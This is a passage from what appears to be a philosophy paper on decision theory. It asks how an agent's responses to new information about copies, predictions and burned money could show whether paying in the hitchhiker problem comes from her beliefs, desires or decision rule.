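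No two rows are the same, but all three pieces of news are needed to distinguish them. Without the news about copies, the possible copy would match the policy-chooser. Without the news of the burning, the carer would match the habitual payer, and without the news that there was no prediction, the policy-chooser would match the habitual payer too. An observer who saw the four women only on ordinary days, when they all pay, could not tell them apart, however many days she watched.

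The test has limits because of the same freedom in assigning beliefs and desires that made the two farmers look alike. An agent who identifies with any accurate prediction of herself, as Cooper and colleagues suggest she might, could still give some probability to being the driver's calculation on paper. She would then pay in the second column and match the policy-chooser throughout. A carer who valued the act of paying, and not the driver's welfare, would pay even if the money was going to be burned, and so would match the habitual payer. A follower of CDT who wanted to pay exactly those people whose help had depended on predicting her would match the policy-chooser in every column, but her utility function would then contain the policy-chooser's rule.

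Someone who resolved in the desert to pay, as Spohn recommends, and then refused to reconsider whatever news she heard would also look like the habitual payer. The two could be told apart if the news came earlier. If both learned in the desert that the driver picks up everyone, the person who decides for reasons would see no point in resolving to pay, but the habitual payer would still pay on arrival. In biology, a similar change of circumstances could distinguish an animal that cares about its relatives from one that helps whoever is nearby, even though a theorist can describe the behaviour of both with the same inclusive-fitness payoffs.

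A single pattern of choice therefore can't show whether an agent's origins have affected her beliefs, her desires or her decision rule. Her response to new information can, if the observer holds some things fixed, such as what she wants and what she is willing to count as herself. The most useful information is often about her origins, because the rival accounts disagree about which facts about them should change what she does. The possible copy cares how the driver made the prediction, the policy-chooser cares only whether it depended on her, and the carer ignores the prediction. Even if we knew which of these a hitchhiker was, we still wouldn't know whether she is right to pay.
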